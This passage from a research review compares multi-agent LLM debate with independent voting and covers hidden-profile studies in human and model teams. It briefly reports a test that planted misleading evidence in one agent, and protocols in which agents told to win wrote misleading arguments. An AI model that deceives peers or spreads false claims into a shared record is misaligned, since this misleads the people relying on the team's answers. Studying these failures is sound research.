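A wins if the members pool everything they know, but B wins 3 to 0 if they vote without talking. Adding voters with the same kind of information would only increase B's majority.

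The members don't need to pool everything to choose A. If each member mentions one private fact, everyone knows five facts for A and four for B, and a member who simply counts will switch to A. But if the meeting opens with each member naming a favourite, all three say B, and nobody sees a reason to go through the details. Delphi, a procedure that passes anonymous answers between members over several rounds, would have the same problem if the members sent only their answers.

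### Groups of people

Stasser and Titus tested this with students who met in groups of four to choose a student body president from three candidates. Candidate A had eight desirable attributes and the others had four each. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each member read about only two of A's desirable attributes, although the members together had read about all eight. Only about 18% of these groups chose A. Judging by what members remembered afterwards, the discussions had mostly reinforced their initial one-sided views.

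Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, covering more than 3,000 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. The groups with divided information also mentioned many more shared facts than private ones, a difference of two standard deviations.

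Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave each attribute a score and paid people for choosing the best candidate, so that the result would not depend on students' differing views of what makes a good candidate. The groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

### Why private facts stay private

The simplest explanation is that more people can bring up a shared fact. If $k$ members know a fact and each mentions it with probability $p$, then

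$$P(\text{the fact comes up}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.3$, a private fact comes up 30% of the time and a fact known to all three members 66% of the time. In the example, an average of 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A would come up, even though A has nearly twice as many. To prefer A, a member must hear at least two of the four private facts that the others hold, which happens 35% of the time. Larger groups make the imbalance worse. With six members, a shared fact would come up 88% of the time and a private one still 30%.

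Members also tend to defend their first preference. Stasser and Titus suggest that people more easily recall facts that fit their preference, and that others expect them to argue for it. In the example, everyone starts by preferring B, so they all argue for it with facts the others already know.

A third proposal is that shared facts seem more credible because other members can confirm them, and that repetition strengthens this impression. The evidence is mixed. Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) found that people were more likely to switch to the better option when nobody repeated the shared facts. But in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors was up for a teaching award, and the quality of their decisions depended only on how much private information they discussed.

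People can miss the best option even when all the facts are shared. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave participants misleading information about job candidates, then a written discussion that contained all the facts. Most still missed the best candidate. No group was present to pressure them, so part of the problem lies in how individuals weigh new facts after forming a preference. Forgetting may also contribute, since the analysis by Lightle and colleagues suggests that group members had forgotten much of what they could have shared.

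### HiddenBench

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) describe HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles for language models that they first released in 2025. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments with people, and selected the other 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept the generated tasks that GPT-4.1 solved at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's share.

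In one task, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. They can cross a bridge to West City, take a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill, where a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. Each leader also knows one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire is blocking the truck.

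The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. Each fact sounds fairly harmless alone, so a leader may not realise it is worth mentioning.

The agents take turns speaking and then vote. Nobody tells them that their information differs, and the prompt limits each message to one or two sentences, which probably makes pooling harder. The score is the share of agents that choose the right option.

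Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Before discussion, between 8% and 22% of agents were right, depending on the model. After discussion, average accuracy was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its teams did.

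People pooled information somewhat better than GPT-4.1 on the three tasks that Li and colleagues wrote. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, just over half the way to the 60.4% they reached with all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, less than a third of the way to the 73.3% it reached with all the facts.

These models are no longer current. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) ran HiddenBench with four copies of the newer Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 68.8% after two rounds of ordinary debate. Teams of newer models evidently pool more of what they know, although a single agent with all the facts and a similar token budget scored 94.2%.

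The next table shows how different instructions affected GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks.

| Instruction | Agents right after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Cooperate | 20.0% |
| Think step by step | 22.2% |
| Members may have different information | 36.7% |
| Share all your information | 46.7% |
| Dissent (given to one agent of the four) | 49.2% |

With so few tasks, a figure can easily be off by seven points, so only the last two instructions clearly helped. Even when explicitly told to share everything, the team fell well short of 73.3%.

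Longer discussions did not solve the problem. Accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, though the final drop may be due to chance. Teams of three gained 35 points from discussion, while teams of seven gained less than one point. But Li and colleagues tested teams of seven on only five tasks, and the larger teams also faced a harder problem because each extra member held another fact that the team needed.

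### Failing to mention, to ask or to use

To find out where the teams went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The teams had failed mainly because the agents didn't mention what they knew. Once the models had the facts, they could use them, unlike the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment.

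The starting scores are suspiciously low, since Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 55.0% over all 65 tasks, so the gains may be exaggerated. The accuracy after full disclosure is still high.

Some errors also arose because agents failed to use facts that others had disclosed. In another condition, a secretary with no facts of its own summarised what the agents had disclosed so far, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy rose to 71.3%. This suggests that its agents had mentioned many of the necessary facts without using them. GPT-4.1 reached only 24.1%, presumably because its agents had disclosed less to summarise.

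There is less evidence on whether asking questions helps. Li and colleagues noticed that agents in the best teams said when a fact was new to them and asked for missing information, while agents in weaker teams agreed quickly. They did not test the effect of questions separately.

Reasoning models' tendency to share only the evidence for their own answers also keeps facts hidden. To measure this, Mansuri and colleagues gave teams of five a hiring decision in which each agent could disclose one private finding per round. They measured how often the disclosed evidence was sufficient to identify the better candidate (the pooling rate) and how often the team then chose correctly (the utilisation rate). Teams almost never succeeded without sufficient evidence, so

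$$\text{team accuracy} \approx \text{pooling rate} \times \text{utilisation rate}$$

GPT-4o mini had a higher pooling rate and a lower utilisation rate than the reasoning models. Although it was the weaker model, it gained more from discussion. The reasoning models' selective sharing resembles the advocacy that Stasser and Titus described in people.

A new fact may not change a team's answer once its members have agreed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, on subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. The debates show how agents respond to corrections, although they were not hidden profiles. An AI system labelled the errors in each debate, and its labels agreed well with human ones.

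The study reports a failure to recover or correct in 94.9% of these debates. That is nearly true by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct it. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| A wrong framing that persists | 8% | 60% |

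Faulty reasoning was as common in the failed debates as in the others, so the two sets differed mostly in what happened afterwards. However, the failed debates were labeled through a search for failures, which may have widened the measured gaps. Pitre and colleagues also found that a correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and lost to the majority in 13.5%.

These experiments suggest that models mostly fail to mention private facts, but use facts well if they get them before the group has settled on an answer. Having each model share all its facts in its first message prevents both omission and late disclosure.

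### How much dissent a team can lose

Mansuri and colleagues also worked out when a small correct minority can win over a team that is almost entirely wrong. Their model has three rates:

- $c$ is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- $a$ is how often an agent that does so also adopts that answer privately.
- $\gamma$ is the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer.

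In each round, the share of agents that privately hold the right answer grows by a factor of $1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$. It therefore increases only if $c$ is below

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

If $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the critical rate is 0.55, so the right answer spreads only if agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time.

The researchers estimated these rates for nine models. On their hiring task, HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, teams gained less from discussion the further $c$ rose above $c^*$. Instructions changed $c$ in the expected direction. Agents hid more disagreement when told that the team valued cohesion, and less when told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement.

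The model tracks answers but not facts, a serious omission for a hidden profile. It underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority, and those recoveries happened when members shared private facts.

### Remedies

The study *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups of people with a devil's advocate, a member assigned to disagree, made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict. With language models, the effect of a dissenter depends on the model. One dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy in the table above but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6% on the same tasks.

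Li and colleagues succeeded more consistently with a short procedure, without telling agents that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the 18 tasks with the low starting scores, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

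Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, used a controller that decides who speaks next and what they should talk about. Each round works like this:

1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is.
2. The controller measures the group's uncertainty and disagreement, how much new evidence the last message contained, and whether the group is agreeing without good evidence.
3. It then chooses a request, such as challenging the leading answer, explaining a disagreement or supplying a new fact.
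4. The agent that disagrees most with the group answers challenges and explains disagreements. The agent that has spoken least supplies facts.

Across 12 models, average accuracy on HiddenBench was 26% when agents just took turns, 70% when agents had all the facts but did not talk, and 83% with a controller that followed simple fixed rules. Accuracy fell most when the controller no longer asked quiet agents for facts, which is the best evidence so far that asking helps.

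The size of the gain is less certain. The controllers' scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the others fit the full 65 tasks, which suggests that they were scored on different sets of tasks. The controller also tries out alternative requests before choosing one, which takes extra computation. Babu and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee for its choices, but the guarantee covers a score for the state of the discussion, not the final answer.

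He and colleagues did account for token use when they compared ways of sharing information among four copies of Qwen3.8-27B. They expressed each team's token use as the number of independent agents that could run on the same number of tokens.

| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy | Cost in independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on a common board | 36.9% | 8.6 |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 |
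| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts differ | 84.1% | 11.1 |
| Everyone's facts, with comments | 88.1% | 7.9 |
| Forwarded private facts only | 95.9% | 6.2 |
| Forwarded private facts and a record of everyone's facts | 97.2% | 6.0 |

Of the six methods, the two in which agents forwarded their private facts used the fewest resources and were the most accurate. Teams that read everyone's facts with comments did worse, and in one case an argument in the comments misled an agent that had all the facts. Sincere arguments based on partial information can evidently do harm.

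### When keeping agents apart fails

These results show a clear limit to the advice to keep agents apart. With the same budget as the team that exchanged only facts, at least one independent agent would have been right on 65% of the HiddenBench tasks, so no vote or judge choosing among the independent answers could have scored higher than 65%. The team scored 95.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, where every agent saw the whole question, debate among copies of the same model did not reliably beat a single agent.

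*Group composition and decision making* (Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale) found a similar split among people who had to identify a suspect. Groups of strangers tended to combine their opinions and did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups that included people who knew each other tended to pool information and did best when the clues were divided among members.

Agents can exchange facts and still form their answers separately if they withhold their opinions until they have shared the facts. This is easy on HiddenBench, where each agent has only about one fact to pass on, but harder when the agents must first find the facts. In another of He and colleagues' tasks, the answer was spread over more documents than one agent could read. Agents that organised themselves opened many of the same documents and scored 20.0%, while a team with assigned reading scored 93.0%.

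Passing on facts is also risky if some of them are false. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in each team misleading evidence about a patient or a disaster, and added false claims to the team's shared information. Across seven models, teams answered the question correctly 64.7% of the time but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time. Many right answers did not depend on the false facts, which stayed in the team's shared record for later questions.

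A team can also lose facts and still answer a single question correctly. When all the information was reliable but divided among the agents, the quality of the shared record was about 34% lower than when the team started with everything, but accuracy was only 7% to 12% lower. A team that will face further questions should therefore check which facts it has kept, even when its first answer is right.

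## Debate compared with independent voting: the experiments

On most benchmarks every agent sees the whole question, so the agents have no private facts to pool. Debate then has to beat a vote on the agents' first answers, which is simpler and uses less compute. In most experiments that compare the two, voting matches or beats debate.

### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment that compares debate only with a single agent mixes two effects, the gain from having several answers and the effect of letting agents read them:

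$$\text{debate} - \text{one agent} = (\text{vote} - \text{one agent}) + (\text{debate} - \text{vote})$$

In one of Choi and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.9% when answering alone, 87.3% with a vote over five separate answers, and 79.3% after a debate among five copies. Using five answers instead of one added 13.4 points, but debate reduced that gain by 8.0 points, to 5.4.

A vote baseline is necessary but not sufficient. A fair test also needs:

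- **The same models and prompts.** If only the voters receive an instruction to reason step by step, the test partly measures that instruction.
- **The same budget.** Three agents that answer and then exchange twice write nine answers, so their proper rival is a vote over nine. Debate still uses more tokens, because agents also read. When ten agents each read nine peers, every exchange involves 90 answers read for ten written.
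- **A second look without peers.** Agents in a debate get to reconsider, and some would have corrected themselves anyway.
- **Enough questions.** Suppose that on 10% of questions exactly one of the two methods is right. With $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$. For 300 questions that is 1.8 points, so a gap of three points could easily be chance.

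Few experiments meet all of these conditions. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, concludes that researchers have mostly settled on one design by convention, without systematic comparison. It leaves cost-aware benchmarks to future work.

### Early doubts

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, used GPT-3.5 to test several debate methods on seven sets of questions, three of them medical. They compared these methods with alternatives including *self-consistency*, a form of independent voting that samples several answers from one model and takes the most common. With each method at its best settings, the standard debate protocol beat self-consistency on two sets, tied on two and lost on three. Settings that worked well on one set often did poorly on another. When the researchers chose the settings using other datasets of the same kind,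 self-consistency was one of the two best methods on medical questions. On the non-medical questions, it was one of only two methods that did better than a single agent.

Smit and colleagues found that accuracy in Liang and colleagues' version of debate, where the second agent is told to disagree, depended heavily on what percentage of the time agents were told to agree. Telling them to agree more often raised accuracy by about 15% on a set of US medical licensing questions. At 90% agreement, the method went from worst to best on the full medical dataset. On 50 counter-intuitive arithmetic puzzles, disagreement helped instead.

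A debater that agrees 90% of the time offers little opposition, so the medical gain probably came from undoing the harm of forced disagreement. With the original instructions, the final answers had been less accurate than the first agent's opening answer. The researchers also chose the 90% setting on a subset of the same medical dataset, which inflates the measured gain.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, found that a single agent with a strong prompt did almost as well as the best discussion method. Discussion did better only when the prompt contained no worked examples. They compared discussion with a single agent, not a vote, but the finding suggests that a weak prompt can make debate look better than it is.

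Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (since retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing about six model calls per question. No debate method significantly beat a single model reasoning step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Voting usually did better than the single model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o-mini on five of the benchmarks.

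| Benchmark | One agent, direct answer | One agent, step by step | Vote, step by step | Standard debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 62.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.5 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80.7 |
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 71.7 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 |

The last two columns are not quite comparable, because the voters were instructed to think step by step and the standard debaters were not. On MMLU, debate improved on the direct answer by over nine points, but the instruction alone improved on it by fifteen. Zhang and colleagues report that adding the instruction to debate helped, so the table overstates debate's disadvantage. The missing instruction does not explain all of it, because three of the five debate methods already included step-by-step reasoning and also did poorly.

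Zhang and colleagues propose mixing models as a remedy. When each reply came at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, standard debate averaged 76.7% on the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when GPT-4o-mini debated copies of itself and 69.9% when Llama did. The researchers compared the mixed debate with single agents but not with a vote. In their results, a plain vote over GPT-4o-mini's answers beat the mixed debate on five of the seven benchmarks where a vote was possible.

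### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the first answers of the same number of agents. The next table shows their results for five copies of each model, using fully connected debates with two exchanges.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B alone | Debate | Vote | Llama-3.1-8B alone | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
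| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine (MMLU) | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic (MMLU) | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better reply) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
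| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

Llama did slightly better, at 69.9%, when each agent read only some of its peers. For both models, even the best form of debate averaged about three points lower than a vote. Debate had the advantage of more answers, since five agents with two exchanges write fifteen and the vote used five.

The two models differ in a way the averages don't show. With Qwen, debate trailed voting overall only because of arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. Debate led on four of them, by two to eight questions each, and tied on the fifth. Margins that small are not evidence that either method is better. Voting's advantage was broader with Llama, where it won on five of the seven benchmarks.

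On the arithmetic task, Qwen agents averaged 81.4% correct alone but only 54.0% after the first exchange. Wrong peers may have persuaded them. But Choi and colleagues also capped responses at 512 tokens and required the answer in a fixed format at the end, so agents that discussed their peers at length may have run out of tokens before answering. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

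Longer debates produced lower scores. Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two exchanges to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five, which is below the score of one agent working alone.

Choi and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and 86.7% on HellaSwag, while two-exchange debate scored 94.0% and 86.3%. With three GPT-4 agents and one exchange, debate and voting were within a percentage point of each other on all four benchmarks. So neither method had a clear lead with the stronger models, whereas voting had one with the weaker models.

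The main exception involved personas. When agents played a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.2% on professional medicine with debate and 82.4% with voting, a difference of five questions out of 272. With a different set of personas on GSM8K, the same form of debate scored 80.3% and voting 93.7%.

### Ten agents and two controls

None of these experiments shows what the debaters would have gained from simply answering again. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with teams of ten copies of a small model. After round 0, the agents revised their answers twice under one of three conditions:

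1. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers.
2. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer.
3. In the unrelated-reasoning condition, it read reasoning about other problems, which lengthened the prompt without adding anything about the question.

Every condition ended with a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard (a version of GSM8K with large, awkward numbers) and MMLU-Hard (a combination of five difficult MMLU subjects).

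| Model and questions | One agent | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

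Debate scored below self-correction in every row, though both Llama differences could be chance.

The top row shows why comparing debate only with a vote can mislead. In round 0, at least one of the ten Qwen agents was right on only 39.7% of the GSM-Hard questions, so no vote over those answers could have scored higher. Debate reached 58.8%, but the agents did slightly better by reconsidering alone. The first prompt had limited them to four lines, and the later prompts may just have given them room to do the calculation. In Hao and colleagues' larger experiment, too, reading peers' reasoning improved the majority vote no more than self-reflection did.

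Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents adopted the most common peer answer up to 85.5% of the time, a figure for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, and present this as agents abandoning their own reasoning. But according to captions in their appendix, the measure is the share of all agents whose answer matches the most common peer answer, including those that already held it. On these questions, 87.2% of the agents agreed with their team's most common answer before any exchange, so a rate of 85.5% could occur with hardly any agents changing their answers.

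The other figure, a loss of up to 32.3 points, measures right answers that the vote discarded. After debate on GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral agent was right on 53.0% of questions, but the vote was right on 20.7%. This gap, the recoverable headroom, was larger after self-correction than after debate in five of the six rows. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, it was 41.7 points after self-correction and 24.3 after debate. Debate shrank the gap partly by leaving more questions on which no agent had the right answer. With Qwen on MMLU-Hard, at least one agent was right on 87.7% of questions after self-correction but on only 74.3% after debate.

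Ministral's drop on GSM-Hard is better evidence of harm. In 100 of 300 trials, self-correction ended with the right answer and debate with a wrong one. In 56 of those trials, most of the debating agents had started with the right answer. However, Ministral's accuracy also fell from 48.3% to 31.3% when it read unrelated reasoning, so 17 of the 27.6 points it lost to debate may come from the longer prompt rather than its peers' arguments.

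By the paper's count, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, and nearly all of the extra tokens were in the prompts. Qwen teams generated about 2,400 tokens per GSM-Hard question with either method, but processed 15,800 prompt tokens in debate and 3,100 in self-correction. A single Qwen agent allowed to write at length scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard with 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. Letting a single agent write at length was less reliable elsewhere, and it lowered Ministral's score on GSM-Hard.

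### The same number of answers

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched the budgets more carefully and used far more models. They tested 23 open models, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on a hundred questions from each of four tasks with checkable answers. They compared a debate among three agents, with two rounds of exchange, to a vote over nine separate answers. On average, a single agent scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Voting was clearly better only on CommonsenseQA, by 2.3 points. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

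They ran the same comparison with mixed models, the remedy Zhang and colleagues had proposed. For each of eighty teams of three different models, they compared the team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same models. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

The agents in these debates did correct each other. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. In ten mixed teams followed for longer, the first exchange raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%, and later exchanges added nothing. Debate therefore improved on a vote over the team's first answers, but using the same effort to collect more separate answers seems to work equally well.

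Giving the agents personas lowered debate's average to 81.9%. Ferreira and colleagues chose odd personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so the drop does not contradict the small gain from adding a doctor to a team answering medical questions.

Some matched tests favour debate over voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average lead for debate among open models, though its wins and losses mostly cancelled out. An experiment from October 2026, described later, also found debate ahead.

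### When the scoring decides the winner

Careless scoring can introduce errors larger than differences of one to three points. Choi and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K in two ways. One applied the rules Du and colleagues had used to extract answers from free text, and the other required agents to state the final answer in a fixed format.

| How the researchers read the answers | One agent | Debate | Vote |
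|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' rules | 66.2 | 75.3 | 67.0 |
| Fixed format | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |

Debate beats independent voting by eight points under the older scoring rules but loses by five under the fixed format. Debate may have gained under the older rules partly because agents copied each other's way of stating an answer, which made more answers readable. This may also explain some of debate's advantage in Du and colleagues' founding experiment, though nobody seems to have rescored the original responses.

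Other errors bias the comparison against debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna first limited each answer on MMLU-Hard to 350 tokens. Ministral's responses grew longer as it discussed its peers, and by the last round 82.2% of them were cut off before stating an answer. Debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 points under this limit, but by only 3.3 points when the limit was 1,024 tokens. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates had exceeded some models' context windows. Debate appeared 1.8 points worse than voting before they fixed this, and level with it afterwards.

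A reported win or loss for debate therefore means little unless the researchers counted the unreadable answers in each condition.

### Small models, fixed answers and unguided debate

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger reasoners might use their peers' arguments better. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested one small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On MMLU-Hard it scored 86% by voting on first answers, 87% after self-correction and 90% after debate. On GSM-Hard the corresponding scores were 73%, 73.6% and 72%. Each test had a hundred questions and was run once, so debate's lead on MMLU-Hard amounts to three or four questions.

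The questions also suit voting unusually well, because identical answers are easy to count, while five different plans have no majority. Choi and colleagues had agents summarise 30 news articles and found that the summaries' overlap with reference texts barely changed over the rounds, but overlap is a crude measure of quality. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on essays and research ideas, an AI judge rated the results of debate well above the best of five independent answers. The debate also had a larger budget, but the result is still a reason not to extend the findings on multiple-choice questions to open-ended work.

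Finally, in most of these debates, agents saw their peers' answers and received only a general instruction to reconsider. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to the incentives in common protocols. Agents told to win write misleading arguments, and agents told to reach consensus drop useful disagreements. A protocol that asked for informative and truthful messages detected errors better than earlier debate protocols did, though outperforming other forms of debate is easier than outperforming a vote.

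Very few studies compare debate with voting at equal budgets on the leading models of 2026. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) comes fairly close. With equal budgets of reasoning tokens, single agents built on Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models matched or beat five multi-agent designs, including debate, on questions that require several linked facts. However, it mainly compared debate with one agent thinking for longer, not with a vote. Qian used GPT-5.6 models, but measured whether debate changed their positions, not whether it made them more accurate than a vote.

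Ferreira and colleagues defend using small models by arguing that frontier models already answer nearly everything on the usual benchmarks correctly, which leaves debate nothing to improve. That is a fair reason to avoid GSM8K, but harder tests exist. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team of models tested by Pappu and colleagues scored twice as high after discussion as by vote. But the budgets were unequal, and the team only roughly matched its strongest member, GPT-5, so discussion may have done little more than stop the weaker models from outvoting GPT-5.

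## Why exchange alone does not raise expected accuracy

Debate's poor record against voting may have a mathematical explanation. Choi and colleagues prove that if agents treat each other's answers as tallies and simply add them up, an exchange doesn't change an agent's expected chance of being right. Some debates raise that chance and others lower it, but the gains and losses cancel out on average. Any form of debate that raises the agents' expected accuracy must therefore break at least one of the proof's premises.

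### Fair games and urns

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, whatever has happened so far. "Expected" means the average over many repetitions. If a gambler bets £1 at a time on a fair coin, the gambler's money is a martingale. A gambler with £10 will have £9 or £11 after the next toss, which averages £10. The gambler may end up rich or broke, but past wins or losses never make the next toss favourable.

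The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is a less obvious case. An urn holds three red balls and two blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls rises to 4/6 with probability 3/5 and falls to 3/6 with probability 2/5, so its expected value is

$$\frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{4}{6} + \frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{3}{6} = \frac{3}{5}$$

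Drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw, so early luck has a lasting effect. The share of red eventually settles, perhaps near 90% in one urn and 20% in another, but across many urns it still averages 60%.

### The proof

Choi and colleagues model each agent as a kind of urn. Its *belief vector* $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K)$ contains a positive number for each of the $K$ options, like a count of balls. The agent gives answer $k$ with probability $\alpha_k / S$, where $S$ is the sum of these numbers. If option 1 is right, $p = \alpha_1/S$ is both the agent's belief in the right answer and its chance of giving it.

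In each round the agent reads $n$ answers, including its own last one, and adds one to an option's count for every answer that chose it. Let $\bar p$ be the average belief in the right answer among the agents it reads. On average, $n\bar p$ of the answers are right. The agent already had $pS$ counts for the right answer, so

$$\text{expected new belief} = \frac{pS + n\bar p}{S+n}$$

If $\bar p = p$, the numerator is $p(S+n)$ and the expected new belief is $p$. The agent's belief is therefore a martingale whenever it equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other always meet this condition, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. An agent that reads only itself also meets it, so self-reflection leaves the expected belief unchanged in this model too.

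### Five agents, one exchange

Suppose five fully connected agents each start with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each is right 60% of the time, and a vote over their round 0 answers is right 68.3% of the time. After reading all five answers, every agent has ten counts.

| Right answers in round 0 | Probability | Each agent's new belief | Chance that a new vote is right |
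|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% | 94.2% |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 60% | 66.7% |

The average agent is exactly as accurate as before, but the vote is slightly less accurate. In round 0, the agents' errors were independent. Now all five have added the same round-0 answers, so if too many of those were wrong, every agent is more likely to err. Their errors have a correlation of 0.05, which makes the five agents equivalent to about 4.2 independent voters by the effective-number formula. A second exchange lowers the vote's accuracy to 66.2%.

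An exchange can sometimes make the vote more accurate. If the agents start with two counts for the right answer and three for the wrong one, an exchange raises the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%, because luck shared among the agents occasionally gives the right answer a majority in a team that would normally lose. Choi and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that they have proved "majority vote does essentially all the work". The theorem is about a single agent's belief and does not rule out that a vote after debate can be more accurate than a vote before it.

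### How closely real debates fit

To test the prediction, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents, before any vote, over five exchanges. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on professional medicine stayed within 0.2 points of 80.2%. On formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which looks more like a steady decline than the constant expected accuracy that was predicted.

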